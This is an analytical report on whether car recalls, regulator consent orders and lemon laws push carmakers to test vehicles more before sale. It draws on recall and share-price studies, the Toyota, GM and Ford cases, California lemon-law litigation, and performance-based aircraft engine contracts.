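Researchers have also studied whether firms that recall cars go on to have fewer recalls. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) covers every recall by makers of passenger cars sold in the United States from 1966 to 1999. It separates voluntary recalls, which the maker started, from those the regulator forced on it. Voluntary recalls reduced later forced recalls more than forced recalls did. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this partly to firms learning less deeply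 from forced recalls, because a firm under orders tends to get defensive and do only what it must, while one that chose to act is more likely to look for the cause. The effect differed between specialist carmakers and those with a broad range.

If this is right, a regulator that relies on ordering recalls gets existing cars repaired but does less to improve later ones. But a firm's forced recalls could also fall simply because it has become used to recalling cars early, leaving the regulator fewer recalls to force, even if its cars have just as many defects as before.

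Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, found that carmakers with middling reputations had the worst recall rates between 1975 and 1999. Rhee argues that firms at the bottom know they have a problem, firms at the top have high standards to live up to, and those in between feel neither pressure as strongly. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the most respected brands respond least. Rhee also cites earlier work showing that the market punishes well-regarded makers more for a recall, which should give them more reason to improve. Both findings could be correct, since the studies cover different years and one counts recalls while the other counts owners' complaints. The effect of reputation on how carmakers respond to recalls therefore remains uncertain.

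The number of recalls is a poor measure of the number of defects. Geng and Shi (2024), in *Do multinationals discriminate?*, compared recalls of car models sold in both the United States and China between 2004 and 2020. On average, carmakers recalled in China only 12 to 13 per cent of the models that they had recalled in the United States. The gap narrowed when official Chinese news outlets reported the American recall, and again after a 2012 regulation required more openness. Some Chinese-built versions may have used different parts, but that would not explain why the gap narrowed in these cases.

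Politics also affects recalls within the United States. Singh found that each additional $417,000 or so of lobbying was associated with one fewer voluntary recall, and that the regulator tended to favour firms that lobbied. If a carmaker has fewer recalls after an expensive one, the drop could therefore reflect more lobbying rather than more reliable cars.

Car recalls also seem to come in waves. *Subverting Process-Based Controls* describes this pattern and uses a simulation to argue that it is partly caused by opportunism spreading among connected firms and suppliers. Whatever the cause, recalls will normally fall after a peak, even if engineers have learned nothing. *Product Recall*, a review of marketing research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, lists as a potential generalization that recalls tend to reduce later recalls, and adds that no meta-analysis has yet pooled the evidence.

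### Fewer accidents from repaired cars

The evidence that recalls make cars already on the road safer is more direct. Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011), in *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?*, combined accident records of individual drivers with recall data for each model. They grouped drivers of the same model and followed the groups over time, because the records covered different drivers each year. A 10 per cent increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.78 to 1.6 per cent.

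Several details suggest that the repairs were responsible. The effect was larger for recalls classed as hazardous in the data. It was especially strong for injury accidents among vehicles more likely to be at fault, and much weaker for accidents that only damaged property. Models whose owners more often got the repair done had fewer accidents in the following years, though owners who get repairs done may also drive more carefully, which would explain some of that result.

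None of this shows that carmakers test more. In Spier's model, an effective recall, if anything, gives them a reason to test less. Effective recalls do help explain the injury results of Kalaignanam and colleagues, since replacing parts in old cars would reduce injuries just as building better new cars would.

### What a recall costs shareholders

Recalls can deter carmakers from selling poorly tested cars only if the expected losses are large. The best-known estimate of these losses comes from Jarrell and Peltzman (1985). *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* measured how far share prices fell around a recall announcement, beyond what the market would explain. According to Jovanovic, they found that a firm's value fell by twelve times the direct cost of the recall. Bromiley and Marcus say Jarrell and Peltzman concluded that such losses were enough to deter firms from making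 hazardous products.

Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls behind this estimate and disputed that the losses were significant. Bromiley and Marcus (1989) collected 147 major recalls by American carmakers from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. They analysed the 91 that the *Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at in the preceding year. Share prices fell by an abnormal 0.64 per cent over the day of the announcement and the day before. About a week later they rose by 1.11 per cent, which more than cancelled the loss.

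Bromiley and Marcus then asked what a manager would see in the share price. When they analysed each period separately, the fall was significant only in 1977 and 1978, when NHTSA was enforcing the law so vigorously that firms recalled more cars than they built. The share price rose after about 40 per cent of recalls. On 64 per cent of the announcement days, the newspaper also carried other news about the company, so even an attentive manager would have struggled to tell what investors were reacting to. Engineers deciding whether to repeat a crash test presumably paid even less attention to the share price.

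Recalls may cost carmakers more than a small fall in the share price suggests. Investors expect some recalls every year and will already have marked the shares down for them. They may also hear of a particular recall before the newspapers report it. Bromiley and Marcus looked for such leaks and found that the shares had risen 4 per cent more than expected in the three months before the announcement, so leaks probably do not explain the small fall.

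Later estimates disagree. Stephan, in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, found no significant effect for 201 American car recalls between 1980 and 2016. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covers 1,460 recalls in all industries from 1990 to 2014 and finds significant losses, along with short-term gains for rivals. Across the studies that Astvansh, Antia and Tellis reviewed, the average loss ranged from 0.24 to 17.36 per cent, though some studies found no significant loss and one found a gain of about 6 per cent. Those figures include food and consumer goods, where a recall can threaten a small firm's whole business. For large carmakers, typical losses seem small, except when the regulator is aggressive or the company is already in difficulty.

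Singh found that recalled vehicles lost about 10 per cent of their price in the wholesale used market. Unrecalled cars of the same make and size lost 5.54 per cent, while the same make's cars in other size classes gained 4.91 per cent. Some buyers apparently switched to another of the maker's models, which reduces the harm to the maker.

Jovanovic used the share-price evidence to estimate that a good record was worth about 8.3 per cent of a firm's value in the transport-equipment industry between 1978 and 2007. Even with a loss from each recall of twelve times its direct cost, firms in the model put far too little effort into preventing defects, and the market delivered only 26 per cent of the welfare it could have. Correcting this would take a tax on each recall equal to 60 per cent of the average firm's value and a subsidy to keep firms in business, a policy no legislature is likely to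 try. If Hoffer and colleagues were right about the share prices, the incentive to prevent defects is even weaker.

### The arithmetic of a defective car

Bromiley and Marcus also used figures from the Pinto to analyze a manufacturer's decision whether to sell a defective car. The firm gains if the extra income exceeds the cost of a recall multiplied by its probability. Their figures are in 1981 dollars and assume sales of 1.5 million cars.

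The carmaker saved between $16.5 million and $34.5 million by leaving the fuel tank unchanged. It made another $12.4 million to $20.1 million in profit by launching early instead of spending five to eight months on a fix. Its estimated legal costs were $23.6 million to $33.6 million. Without a recall, its net gain was between $5.3 million and $21 million. On these figures, lawsuits alone would not have made it worthwhile to delay the car and fix the tank.

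A recall would cost between $33.8 million and $150.8 million. The defective car stops being profitable once the chance of a recall exceeds about 4 per cent if the gain is at its smallest and the recall cost at its highest, or once it exceeds 62 per cent if the gain is at its largest and the recall cost at its lowest. These thresholds are so far apart because the high estimates of both the gain and the recall cost are roughly four times the low ones. Most of the uncertainty about the recall cost comes from lost sales and the discounts needed to win buyers back, which are estimated at $1 million to $98 million. Parts and labour cost at most $43 million.

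These estimates were made with hindsight, so Ford's managers did not have them when they approved the design. But the estimates show why a recall law could affect testing in one decade and not in another. A firm with a doubtful fuel tank has to assume that it may well face a recall when NHTSA orders many of them, but it can reasonably launch on time when enforcement is lax. The threat of a recall also works only if managers believe that the regulator will find the defect, which gives some of them a reason to conceal it.

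### Waiting for another firm to go first

A carmaker can reduce the cost of a recall further by choosing when to announce it. *Hiding in the Herd* analyses 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013. It uses a statistical model, originally designed for events such as earthquakes, in which one event temporarily makes others more likely. The model places 73 per cent of the recalls in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days, and had one leading recall and seven or eight followers.

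The first recall in a cluster cost its maker up to 67 per cent more on the stock market than a later one. The penalty for going first grew with the time since the previous cluster, and the advantage of following shrank as time passed after the first recall. After a quiet spell, each firm therefore has a reason to wait for a competitor to announce a recall first, then follow quickly. Roddel (2021), in a University of Notre Dame account of the study, describes the result as unnecessary delay, whether or not the firms intend it.

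Some clusters of recalls may have a more innocent cause. Carmakers share suppliers, so one bad batch of parts can force several of them to recall cars within weeks. A burst of activity at NHTSA could also lead to several recalls at once. Shared parts would not explain why the first firm to announce a recall suffers more, but that may be because the first announcement is the one that surprises investors.

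The clusters of recalls are too short to affect studies that use annual data, such as that of Kalaignanam and colleagues. They matter more for the share-price studies, because an average over all recalls mixes leaders with followers and so understates the loss from going first. For the incentive to test, the existence of a discount for followers probably matters more than its size. Bromiley and Marcus could barely detect a loss, and a 67 per cent surcharge on it is still a small sum to a large carmaker. But a firm that expects to announce its defects at the same time as other carmakers has slightly less to fear from missing them before launch.

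## What did carmakers change in their testing after large recalls?

After scandals, Toyota, General Motors (GM) and Ford each described what goes on in their testing. Their statements are the closest thing to direct evidence on testing in the car industry, because recall counts and share prices don't show what happens in a carmaker's test laboratories. But this evidence has two weaknesses. The companies made the statements while trying to win back customers and placate regulators, and the evidence leaves out any carmaker that lengthened its tests without a scandal.

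### Toyota's four extra weeks

Toyota recalled more than 8.5 million vehicles worldwide in 2009 and 2010. The largest recalls were for cars that could accelerate unintentionally because of faulty pedals or floor mats. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Toyota hopes to spend more time developing vehicles, less time recalling them*, the US government said the problem might have contributed to 93 deaths over ten years. Toyota paid a then-record $16.4 million fine for responding too slowly. It also lost market share in the United States and faced more than 200 lawsuits there.

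In July 2010 Takeshi Uchiyamada, Toyota's executive in charge of research and development, told American reporters that the company would spend about four more weeks developing each new vehicle. Development in Japan took about 24 months on average, so this added roughly 4 per cent. According to Toyota's official history (*Section 3. Recommitment to Quality*), the extra time was for further vehicle testing.

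Uchiyamada said that the extra weeks would extend existing tests and add no new ones. A longer test might catch a pedal that begins to stick as it wears, but it would catch a floor mat that traps the pedal only if somebody had thought to test the car with a loose mat. A new team of 100 engineers who study how customers use their cars, another of Toyota's listed reforms, was better suited to that problem. Toyota also promised to fit new models with a brake override, which cuts engine power if the driver presses both pedals. This design change protects drivers even from causes that the tests have missed.

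The figures for extra staff are less clear. Toyota's list includes the transfer of 1,000 engineers to component design and other quality work. The Christian Science Monitor reported that 1,000 people worked on quality control, about 50 per cent more than before, which would mean an increase of only about 330. Some of the reorganisation also predated the recalls. Mark Rechtin, a motor-industry journalist, reported that the new layer of engineering managers and the smaller work teams were part of a programme Toyota began in 2007.

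No regulator had ordered the extra four weeks of development, and Toyota announced them while the lawsuits were still pending. The fine was less than $2 per recalled vehicle. Toyota was probably more worried about losing buyers in its biggest market, although Congress was also considering tougher penalties, which gave the company a reason to publicise its reforms. MotorwayAmerica's *Toyota to extend vehicle development time* (2010) reports that Uchiyamada blamed the company's rapid growth, and a company that has grown too fast might slow down even without a recall.

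Toyota's later record is weak evidence of what the extra testing achieved. Toyota and Honda still make the most reliable cars in the Consumer Reports ranking of December 2026, according to *The Most Reliable Cars Are* (White, 2026), but Toyota's quality was an industry benchmark before the recalls too. The recalls that came soon afterwards are no better as evidence. In the same week as Uchiyamada's announcement, Toyota recalled 270,000 cars for faulty valve springs, which it had known about for two years and had already started correcting in new cars.

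### General Motors and the ignition switch

GM's defect was an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position, especially if the driver had a heavy key ring or the car hit a bump. The car then lost power, and in some crashes the airbags might not deploy. In 2014 GM recalled 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States, from model years 2003 to 2011. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) puts the toll at 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

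That May, GM settled with NHTSA through a consent order, in which a company accepts penalties and duties so that both sides avoid a long dispute. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM admitted that it had not reported the defect within five working days, as the law requires, and agreed to pay $35 million. The law allowed $7,000 for each vehicle but capped the total for related violations at $35 million, which GM would have reached with 5,000 cars. The penalty came to about $16 for each car GM recalled.

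The order is almost entirely about cars already on the road. GM had to analyse complaints and warranty claims better, share information between departments and cut the number of steps before a recall decision. It could no longer use the lack of a known cause or repair as a reason to postpone that decision. Every month for a year, it had to give NHTSA a list of the safety concerns it was examining in vehicles already sold. GM and NHTSA also had to work through hypothetical cases together to practise the recall process. The only vehicle test mentioned in the terms was to check whether taking everything else off the key ring would stop the switch from moving.

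GM had also hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate. The order required GM to give NHTSA his full report and to draw up a plan for the recommendations that GM and NHTSA both considered appropriate. The plan could include changes to how GM tested new models, but the order did not require any.

GM's safety organisation had a vice president for global vehicle safety and a director of field investigations. Its investigators look for defects in cars that customers already own. Better investigators may find a bad switch years sooner without GM testing the next one for longer. But their findings could improve later tests. For example, once designers learn that drivers carry heavy key rings, they can hang one from the key when they test the next prototype. The order's rules on sharing information might encourage this, but GM's testing hours are not public.

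The order probably caused much of the change in GM's recall procedures, because GM had to report to NHTSA on each step. The deaths and the prospect of lawsuits must have mattered too, and the order didn't protect GM from criminal charges. Before 2014, NHTSA was a weak threat. It reviewed data on the airbags in 2007 and 2010, and both times decided it had too little evidence to open a formal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

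Noble reports in *Ford had a record-breaking recall year* that GM issued 77 recalls in 2014, a record at the time, and 27 in 2025. The 2014 peak may partly reflect investigators clearing a backlog of old defects, in which case recalls would have fallen somewhat anyway. In J.D. Power's 2026 dependability survey of owners, Chevrolet did better than the industry average of 204 problems per 100 vehicles, with 178, while GMC, another GM brand, did worse, with 229. Both scores come twelve years after the ignition-switch recall, so they are weak evidence of its effects.

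### Ford's tests to failure

Ford has disclosed more about its testing than the other two companies, after a much less deadly defect. It recalled cars with faulty rear-view cameras in 2020 and widened the recall in 2022 and 2024. NHTSA accused it of acting too slowly and supplying incomplete information. Ford disputed this but accepted a consent order in November 2024, according to Carscoops (2024). The $165 million penalty consisted of $65 million paid at once, $55 million deferred and $45 million that Ford had to spend on improvements.

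In this order, NHTSA required Ford to build a test laboratory that uses several kinds of imaging to examine low-voltage electronics, such as circuit boards. Engineers could use it to check new designs or to find out why a customer's camera failed, but NHTSA did not specify which in its announcement. Ford also had to build systems for analysing safety data, sharing documents and tracing parts.

In *Ford Update on Quality and Recalls* (July 2025), Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, wrote that the company had more than doubled its team of safety and technical experts in two years. He also wrote that Ford had greatly increased testing of all new products and was running more steering, braking and engine systems until they broke. Testing the scooter's hinge until it broke would have revealed the crack.

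Ford used to design engines and transmissions for 10 years or 150,000 miles and now aims for 15 years or 225,000 miles, according to *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering* (Ghacham, 2026). One engine plant takes finished engines apart every day and holds back the shipment if it finds a fault. Ford also hired about 300 veteran engineers to look for weaknesses in designs every week, and it runs new software through hundreds of thousands of automated scenarios.

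Much of this started before the consent order. Ford put engineering, manufacturing, purchasing and quality under one manager in 2023. In early 2024 its chief executive, Jim Farley, told investors about new tests and said that Ford had ended the quarter with 60,000 vehicles still at its plants. The Autopian valued these vehicles, all F-150 pickups, at more than $2 billion. Farley believed that the checks had avoided about 12 recalls, but nobody outside Ford can verify that number. Holding back that many trucks hurt the quarter's results, so it is better evidence that Ford changed its testing than a promise would be.

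Repair bills are a likelier reason for Ford to run engines until they fail than the dispute over late camera recalls. In autumn 2024 Ford reported that its quarterly profit had fallen by $100 million from a year earlier, and it blamed warranty costs among other things, according to Automotive Dive. The $165 million penalty is only about 2 per cent of the $7 billion in adjusted operating earnings that Ford forecast for 2025. Ford may still have expected trouble over the cameras, since NHTSA had started asking about them in about 2021.

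### More recalls and better new cars

Ford's recalls rose sharply after the order. It had issued 62 in 2024 by the time of the settlement. In 2025 it issued 153, covering 12,958,128 vehicles (Kalmowitz, 2026, *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs*). By 9 November 2026 it had issued another 85, covering over 14.2 million vehicles (Daily Voice, 2026, *Ford Recalls 78K+ Pickup Trucks, Lincoln SUVs*).

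Galhotra attributes the increase in recalls to Ford looking harder for defects, and some of the evidence supports him. The consent order required Ford to review three years of recalls and file new ones where the old ones had missed vehicles. Noble reports that about 40 of the 2025 recalls were repeats, issued after an audit found that Ford couldn't be sure earlier software repairs had reached the right cars. Testing can also lead to a recall. In June 2026, workers at a Kentucky plant discovered during assembly tests that a tailgate cable could break, and Ford recalled 30,123 pickups.

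Other recalls are harder to explain this way. Hughes (2026) reports in *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right, Has To Re-Recall Over 387,000 Vehicles* that in June 2026 Ford issued a second recall for 387,000 vehicles built between 2012 and 2020 because its first repairs had failed. New models have had defects too. Ford recalled 36,994 Lincoln Navigators from the 2025 to 2027 model years because residue on a touchscreen could make the front passenger seat move by itself. A customer found the fault when the seat reclined onto their legs. A dirty screen is the sort of everyday condition that Ford says its expanded tests now cover.

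Surveys of owners give a better idea of whether new cars have improved, though the age of the cars matters a great deal.

| Measure | Cars covered | Ford | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.D. Power initial quality, 2026 | First 90 days | 152 problems per 100 | Average 175 |
| J.D. Power dependability, 2026 | About three years old | 228 problems per 100 | Average 204 |
| Consumer Reports reliability, reported January 2026 | Brand ranking | 11th | 22nd a year earlier |
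| Recalls in 2025 | Any age | 153 | GM 27 |

J.D. Power (2026) ranked Ford first among mass-market brands in its initial-quality survey. Ford had 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than a year earlier, while the industry average fell by 17. Ford scored poorly in the dependability survey, but the three-year-old cars in that survey date from around 2023, before most of the new testing could have affected them. The two scores are therefore compatible with a real improvement.

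Recalls alone are unlikely to explain an improvement this large. Kalaignanam and colleagues found that even an enormous recall was followed by a drop of less than one problem per 100 cars for an average brand. Testing may not explain all of the improvement either, because Ford also replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, purchasing and manufacturing, and worked with suppliers earlier in development. The survey also counts annoyances unrelated to safety. Across the industry, better cupholders contributed more than anything else to the 2026 improvement, and Ford's largest gain was in infotainment.

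A 90-day survey can't show whether an engine will last 225,000 miles. Warranty costs would be a better measure, because Ford pays for repairs over several years. Galhotra told Noble in January 2026 that these costs were falling but gave no figures, and Ford later said it expected them to fall again in 2026.

### What a consent order can do for testing

Both American orders settled claims about late or incomplete recalls, which helps explain why they deal mainly with finding and reporting defects. Announcing the GM settlement in *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, David Friedman (2014), then NHTSA's acting head, told carmakers to react to possible defects immediately. He said NHTSA had fined six manufacturers a total of $124.5 million over the previous five years. These are small sums for large carmakers. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, has argued that larger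 penalties would make carmakers give safety a higher priority, according to Dolan (2024), in *Ford failed to comply with vehicle recall rules*.

An order about reporting could still encourage testing indirectly, by making it harder for a carmaker to avoid recalling defective cars. Suppose a recall would cost $60 million and managers see a 30 per cent chance that a given defect will lead to one, so the defect's expected recall cost is $18 million. If stricter reporting raises the chance to 90 per cent, the expected cost rises to $54 million. A $3 million test that cuts the chance of the defect from 10 to 4 per cent would then save $3.2 million in expected recall costs instead of $1.1 million, which is enough to cover the cost of the test. The gain from testing could be smaller, because an earlier recall also prevents injuries for which the carmaker might have had to pay.

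The orders are also short compared with the time it takes to develop a car. GM's ran for three years, although a few duties, such as the ban on delaying recall decisions, continue indefinitely. Ford's lasts until November 2027 unless NHTSA adds a fourth year. Developing a car takes two years or more, so some of the first Fords designed entirely under the order may not reach buyers until the outside monitor's term is nearly over.

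## Do lemon laws make manufacturers catch defects before sale?

A gearbox that shudders or a screen that keeps going blank seldom leads to a recall. The owner takes the car back to the dealer under warranty, and if repairs keep failing, a lemon law can force the manufacturer to refund the owner. A defect that might have cost a few hundred dollars to repair then costs the manufacturer many thousands, which should give it a reason to find such defects before sale. California has one of the strongest lemon laws, and its court records make it possible to compare manufacturers.

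### When a repair becomes a refund

California's law requires a carmaker to replace a car or refund its price if it cannot fix a defect under warranty after a reasonable number of attempts. The defect must substantially impair the car's use, value or safety. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1755* (2024), the law presumes that the maker has had enough attempts if, within 18 months or 18,000 miles, two repairs fail to fix a defect that could kill or seriously injure someone, four repairs fail to fix any other defect, or the car spends a total of more than 30 days in the repair shop.

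The buyer can insist on a refund instead of a replacement car. If the maker wilfully broke the law, the court can add a civil penalty of up to twice the buyer's damages. If the buyer wins, the maker also pays the buyer's legal fees.

Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars at $40,000 each, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the gearbox will fail repeatedly in 1 per cent of them. The maker can resell a returned car for $25,000, so each refund costs it $15,000, and 1,000 refunds cost $15 million. A $3 million endurance test that would reveal the fault in time saves $4.5 million on average, so the maker runs it. But if dealers can fix the fault on the first visit for $800, nobody gets a refund and the repairs cost $800,000 in total. The test then saves only $240,000 on average, which is less than it costs.

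A lemon law therefore rewards testing mainly for faults that are hard to diagnose or repair, and even then training mechanics may be cheaper. Many owners also never claim a refund. According to CALPIRG Education Fund's *The Auto Lemon Index*, many give up and sell the car back to a dealer at a substantial loss. If only one owner in four claims a refund, the endurance test saves the maker about $1.1 million, which is not enough to justify running it.

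The civil penalty gives manufacturers little extra reason to test. A maker that wrongly refuses to refund a $40,000 car may owe another $80,000, but it can avoid the penalty by refunding promptly, even if it tested the car badly. The penalty may still help indirectly. In a 1995 case against Porsche, a California appeals court held that a carmaker could learn of every failed repair from its dealers' records, without waiting for the owner to write to it. A maker that collects these records to avoid penalties also finds out which faults its tests missed.

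A lemon-law refund depends on the maker's written warranty, so a maker can reduce the refunds it owes by offering a shorter warranty. A maker that trusts its cars may offer a longer one, because it reassures buyers who can't see how much testing the maker did. *Signaling New Product Reliability with After-Sales Service Contracts* (Bakshi, Kim and Savva, 2015) studies service contracts as this kind of signal.

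### One suit for every 78 cars

CALPIRG, a Californian consumer group, and two partner organisations searched the state's electronic court records and found 34,397 lemon-law suits filed from 2018 to 2021, compared with more than 7 million new vehicles registered. Owners sued General Motors (GM) once for every 78 new vehicles, about 26 times the rate for Toyota (one in 2,029). Law Firm Newswire's *GM Tops List for Commonly Sued Vehicle Manufacturers in California* (2023) lists the next four highest rates as Jaguar Land Rover (one in 83), Fiat Chrysler (one in 107), Nissan (one in 115) and Ford (one in 148).

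If a suit costs the maker $20,000 on average (an invented figure), suits at GM's rate would cost it about $256 for every car it sells in California, compared with $10 for Toyota. GM would then have had a good deal to gain from matching Toyota's rate, but we can't tell from these figures whether it tried. Both firms faced the same law, so the law alone does not explain the gap between them.

The gap in lawsuits could also exist between makers whose cars are equally good. If two makers each sold 1,000 lemons, and one refunded 950 owners as soon as they complained while the other refunded 300, the second would face 14 times as many suits if everyone else sued. CALPIRG thinks quality is probably a large factor, but it also lists how well dealers handle complaints, the length of the warranty and a shortage of qualified technicians. Lawyers also affect the gap, because the maker pays their fees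 when they win, which gives them reason to advertise to owners of a brand they already know how to sue. A maker that sells mostly large pickups full of electronics may well attract more claims than one that sells small saloons, even if both test equally hard.

Lemon law case rates also depend heavily on how researchers count cases. A law firm that searched court filings nationwide for 2013 to 2016 found one adverse result for every 60,926 Toyotas sold, according to Auto Remarketing's *Study shows OEMs involved in most lemon law cases*. That is about a thirtieth of CALPIRG's rate for Toyota in California.

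Independent reliability data only partly match the ranking by suits. Toyota, which had the fewest suits, came first in the Consumer Reports ranking published in December 2025, with Honda fourth. But in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of three-year-old cars, GM's Chevrolet brand did better than the industry average and its GMC brand only about 12 per cent worse. These differences are far smaller than 26 to 1. Lemons are the worst cars a maker builds, so their number could vary more than average quality does, but it seems unlikely that quality alone produced such a gap. The surveyed cars also date from about 2023, after the suits that CALPIRG counted. Chevrolets may have improved in between, or the suits may never have been a good measure of quality.

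Ford has the clearest improvement among the heavily sued makers. Its new cars have recently scored much better with owners. Refunds and legal fees may have added to the warranty costs that worried its managers. But Ford had also replaced many of those managers and was under pressure from the federal safety regulator, so its improvement is weak evidence about the effect of lemon laws.

GM and Ford responded more visibly by trying to reduce the cost of lemon-law suits. GM co-sponsored a bill to change the procedure for these suits. Ford sued a Los Angeles law firm for racketeering, citing years of billing records in which lawyers had allegedly charged for more than 24 hours in a day. *Mastering lemon-law mediation and the binding arbitration of attorney fees* (Fonseca-Kamana, 2026) reports that a court dismissed the case in March 2026. Both firms may also have increased their testing, but that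 would be harder to see because most test programmes, unlike bills and lawsuits, are not public.

### Three times as many suits

The number of suits has grown quickly since CALPIRG's count. The annual figures in Daily Journal's *New lemon law rules fuel surge in lawsuits, spark criticism from attorneys* (2025) come from Bowman and Brooke, a law firm that defends carmakers. In *Surge in Auto Lawsuits Post-AB 1755 Raises Red Flags* (2025), the firm later reported nearly 26,000 suits for the first nine months of 2025.

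| Period | Lemon-law suits in California |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 10,797 |
| 2022 | 14,892 |
| 2023 | 22,655 |
| 2024 | 30,190 |
| January to June 2025 | 19,359 |
| July to September 2025 | about 6,600 |

Other counts give different totals but also show a steep rise. LexisNexis' *What's Behind the Surge of Lawsuits in Los Angeles* reports more than 17,000 claims in Los Angeles and Orange counties in 2024, over three times the number in 2021.

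Cars probably did not become three times worse in three years. In Connecticut, where owners take their complaints to a state-run arbitration programme, applications rose from 80 in 2021 to 146 in 2024, according to the Connecticut Lemon Law Program's *Lemon Law Annual Report 2025*. This suggests that Californian lawyers were not the only cause of the increase, and perhaps cars also became more complicated or repairs slower. But California, with roughly eleven times as many people, had over 150 times as many court cases in nine months as the 165 cases Connecticut's programme received in all of 2025.

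Whatever caused the rise in lawsuits, each extra suit makes a defect more expensive for carmakers. If lemon laws encourage testing, the incentive in California should have grown a great deal between 2021 and 2024. Cars that went on sale in 2024 were largely designed before most of that growth, so any cars that were tested more in response would only now be reaching buyers.

### A reform that carmakers could choose

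California changed its lemon law procedure with AB 1755, which the governor signed in September 2024. GM and an association of consumer lawyers sponsored the bill. Toyota, Honda, Tesla and many other carmakers opposed it, as did consumer groups.

The bill cut the time owners have to sue from four years after the warranty ends to one year, with a limit of six years from delivery. An owner who wants civil penalties must first ask the maker in writing for a refund or replacement. The maker avoids the penalty if it makes an offer within 30 days and completes it within 60. Once a suit begins, both sides must exchange documents early and attempt mediation.

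In theory these changes weaken the incentive to test, especially for durability. Some warranties on electric-car batteries last more than six years. If such a battery fails in the seventh year, the owner can no longer sue for a refund under the new procedure, so the maker has less reason to pay for a test that simulates seven years of charging. A maker can also disregard the risk of penalties until the owner finds the right address for the written notice. But faster refunds might persuade more owners to claim, which would raise the cost of a lemon to the maker.

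A second law, SB 26, made the new procedure optional in April 2025. According to the California Department of Consumer Affairs' *New Lemon Law Procedures*, a maker that opts in cannot leave for five years, and the old rules still apply to the rest. CalMatters (2025) reported that GM, Ford and dozens of makers of motorcycles and recreational vehicles opted in, while Toyota and Honda did not. GM and Ford face many suits, which may be why they chose the rules that limit suits. According to KPBS (2022), Rosemary Shahan, who campaigned for the original law, said in a 2022 webinar that the makers that owners sue most are the ones that regularly try to get the law repealed.

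The early results concern lawyers and courts, and nobody has reported any effect on the cars. Suits averaged about 9,700 a quarter in the first half of 2025 and fell to about 6,600 in the third quarter, just after the notice rule took effect on 1 July. Some lawyers may have filed early to avoid the rule, so the drop could be temporary. Fonseca-Kamana, who represents owners, writes that many manufacturers offer no more than $1,500 in fees for a claim settled before a suit, and that many lawyers now refuse such claims. GM says it went through 218 arbitrations over these fees in 2025 and another 149 in January and February 2026. In *One year later* (2026), Kaufman, another lawyer for owners, considers the effectiveness of the reforms uncertain.

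### The study nobody has done

A causal study would need a lemon law that affected some carmakers more than others. American states passed their laws at different times in the 1980s, China introduced national repair-and-refund rules for cars in 2013, and South Korea's lemon law took effect in 2019. No published study appears to use any of these changes to measure the effect of lemon laws on defects in new cars, let alone on testing before sale. The claim that lemon laws make manufacturers test more therefore rests on theory.

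Each of the three changes would be hard to study. American carmakers sell the same models in every state, so comparing states would reveal little. A comparison over time would be confounded by Japanese competition, which was already improving Detroit's cars. China tightened its recall regulation within about a year of the refund rules, so their effects are hard to separate. In South Korea, a foreign maker that sells only a small share of its cars there has little reason to change how it tests them.

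The American laws still offer the best chance of answering this question, if researchers compare car models instead of states. Some models sold mainly in states that passed lemon laws early, and others mainly in states that passed them late. Suppose that by 1985 the laws covered 60 per cent of one model's sales and 20 per cent of another's. When each maker replaces its model with a new design, early faults fall by 12 per 100 cars for the first and by 8 for the second. The extra 40 percentage points of coverage then go with an extra fall of 4 faults per 100 cars, which implies a fall of about 10 more with full coverage than with none. A real study would need many models, and evidence that their faults had followed similar trends before the laws.

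A study of this question should count only faults in the first few months of ownership, and only in cars whose design began after the laws passed. It would also need dealers' repair records. If the laws mainly improved repairs, dealers would fix more cars in one visit, but new cars would arrive with as many faults as before. A drop in early faults could also come from a better supplier, so the study would need the mileage that each maker's prototypes covered on the test track. Some of those records may survive in company archives or old lawsuit files.

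GM and Ford opted in to California's optional procedure, while Toyota and Honda did not. Comparing the two groups won't reliably show the procedure's effect, because manufacturers chose whether to opt in, partly based on how often owners sued them. Ford had also begun to expand its testing before it opted in. If Ford's cars improve more than Toyota's over the next five years, a weaker lemon law probably won't be the reason.

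### Engines paid for by the flying hour

The nearest substitute for direct evidence comes from aircraft engines. An airline traditionally pays the engine maker for parts and labour whenever an engine needs work, so the maker earns more when engines fail. Under a performance-based contract, the airline pays a fixed fee for every hour it flies, and the maker pays for repairs, as it would under a strong warranty.

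*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine, 2012) compared the two kinds of contract and found reliability 25 to 40 per cent higher under the performance-based ones. A 2009 draft put the gain at 10 to 25 per cent. According to the draft, the data came from Rolls-Royce and covered 763 engines of five models, belonging to 62 customers, between July 2002 and July 2007. The study measured reliability as the average number of flying hours between removals of the engine for repair or maintenance.

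Airlines choose their contracts, and an airline that works its engines hard may be keener to have the maker bear the cost of repairs. Guajardo and colleagues therefore used two equations. One predicts which contract a customer will choose, partly from the size of its fleet. The other is, in simplified form,

hours between removals = effect of engine age and model + δ × contract + unexplained part,

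where "contract" is 1 for a performance-based contract and 0 for a traditional one, so δ is the gain from paying by the hour. The method allows the unexplained parts of the two equations to be correlated, to correct for unobserved differences between the customers who choose each contract.

In the draft's raw averages, engines on performance-based contracts ran for 3,369 hours between removals, about 9 per cent less than the 3,712 hours for engines on traditional contracts. The positive result appears only after the adjustments, and it is only as credible as the model of how customers choose. The sample also leaves out engines that were never removed during the five years, which may include some of the most reliable.

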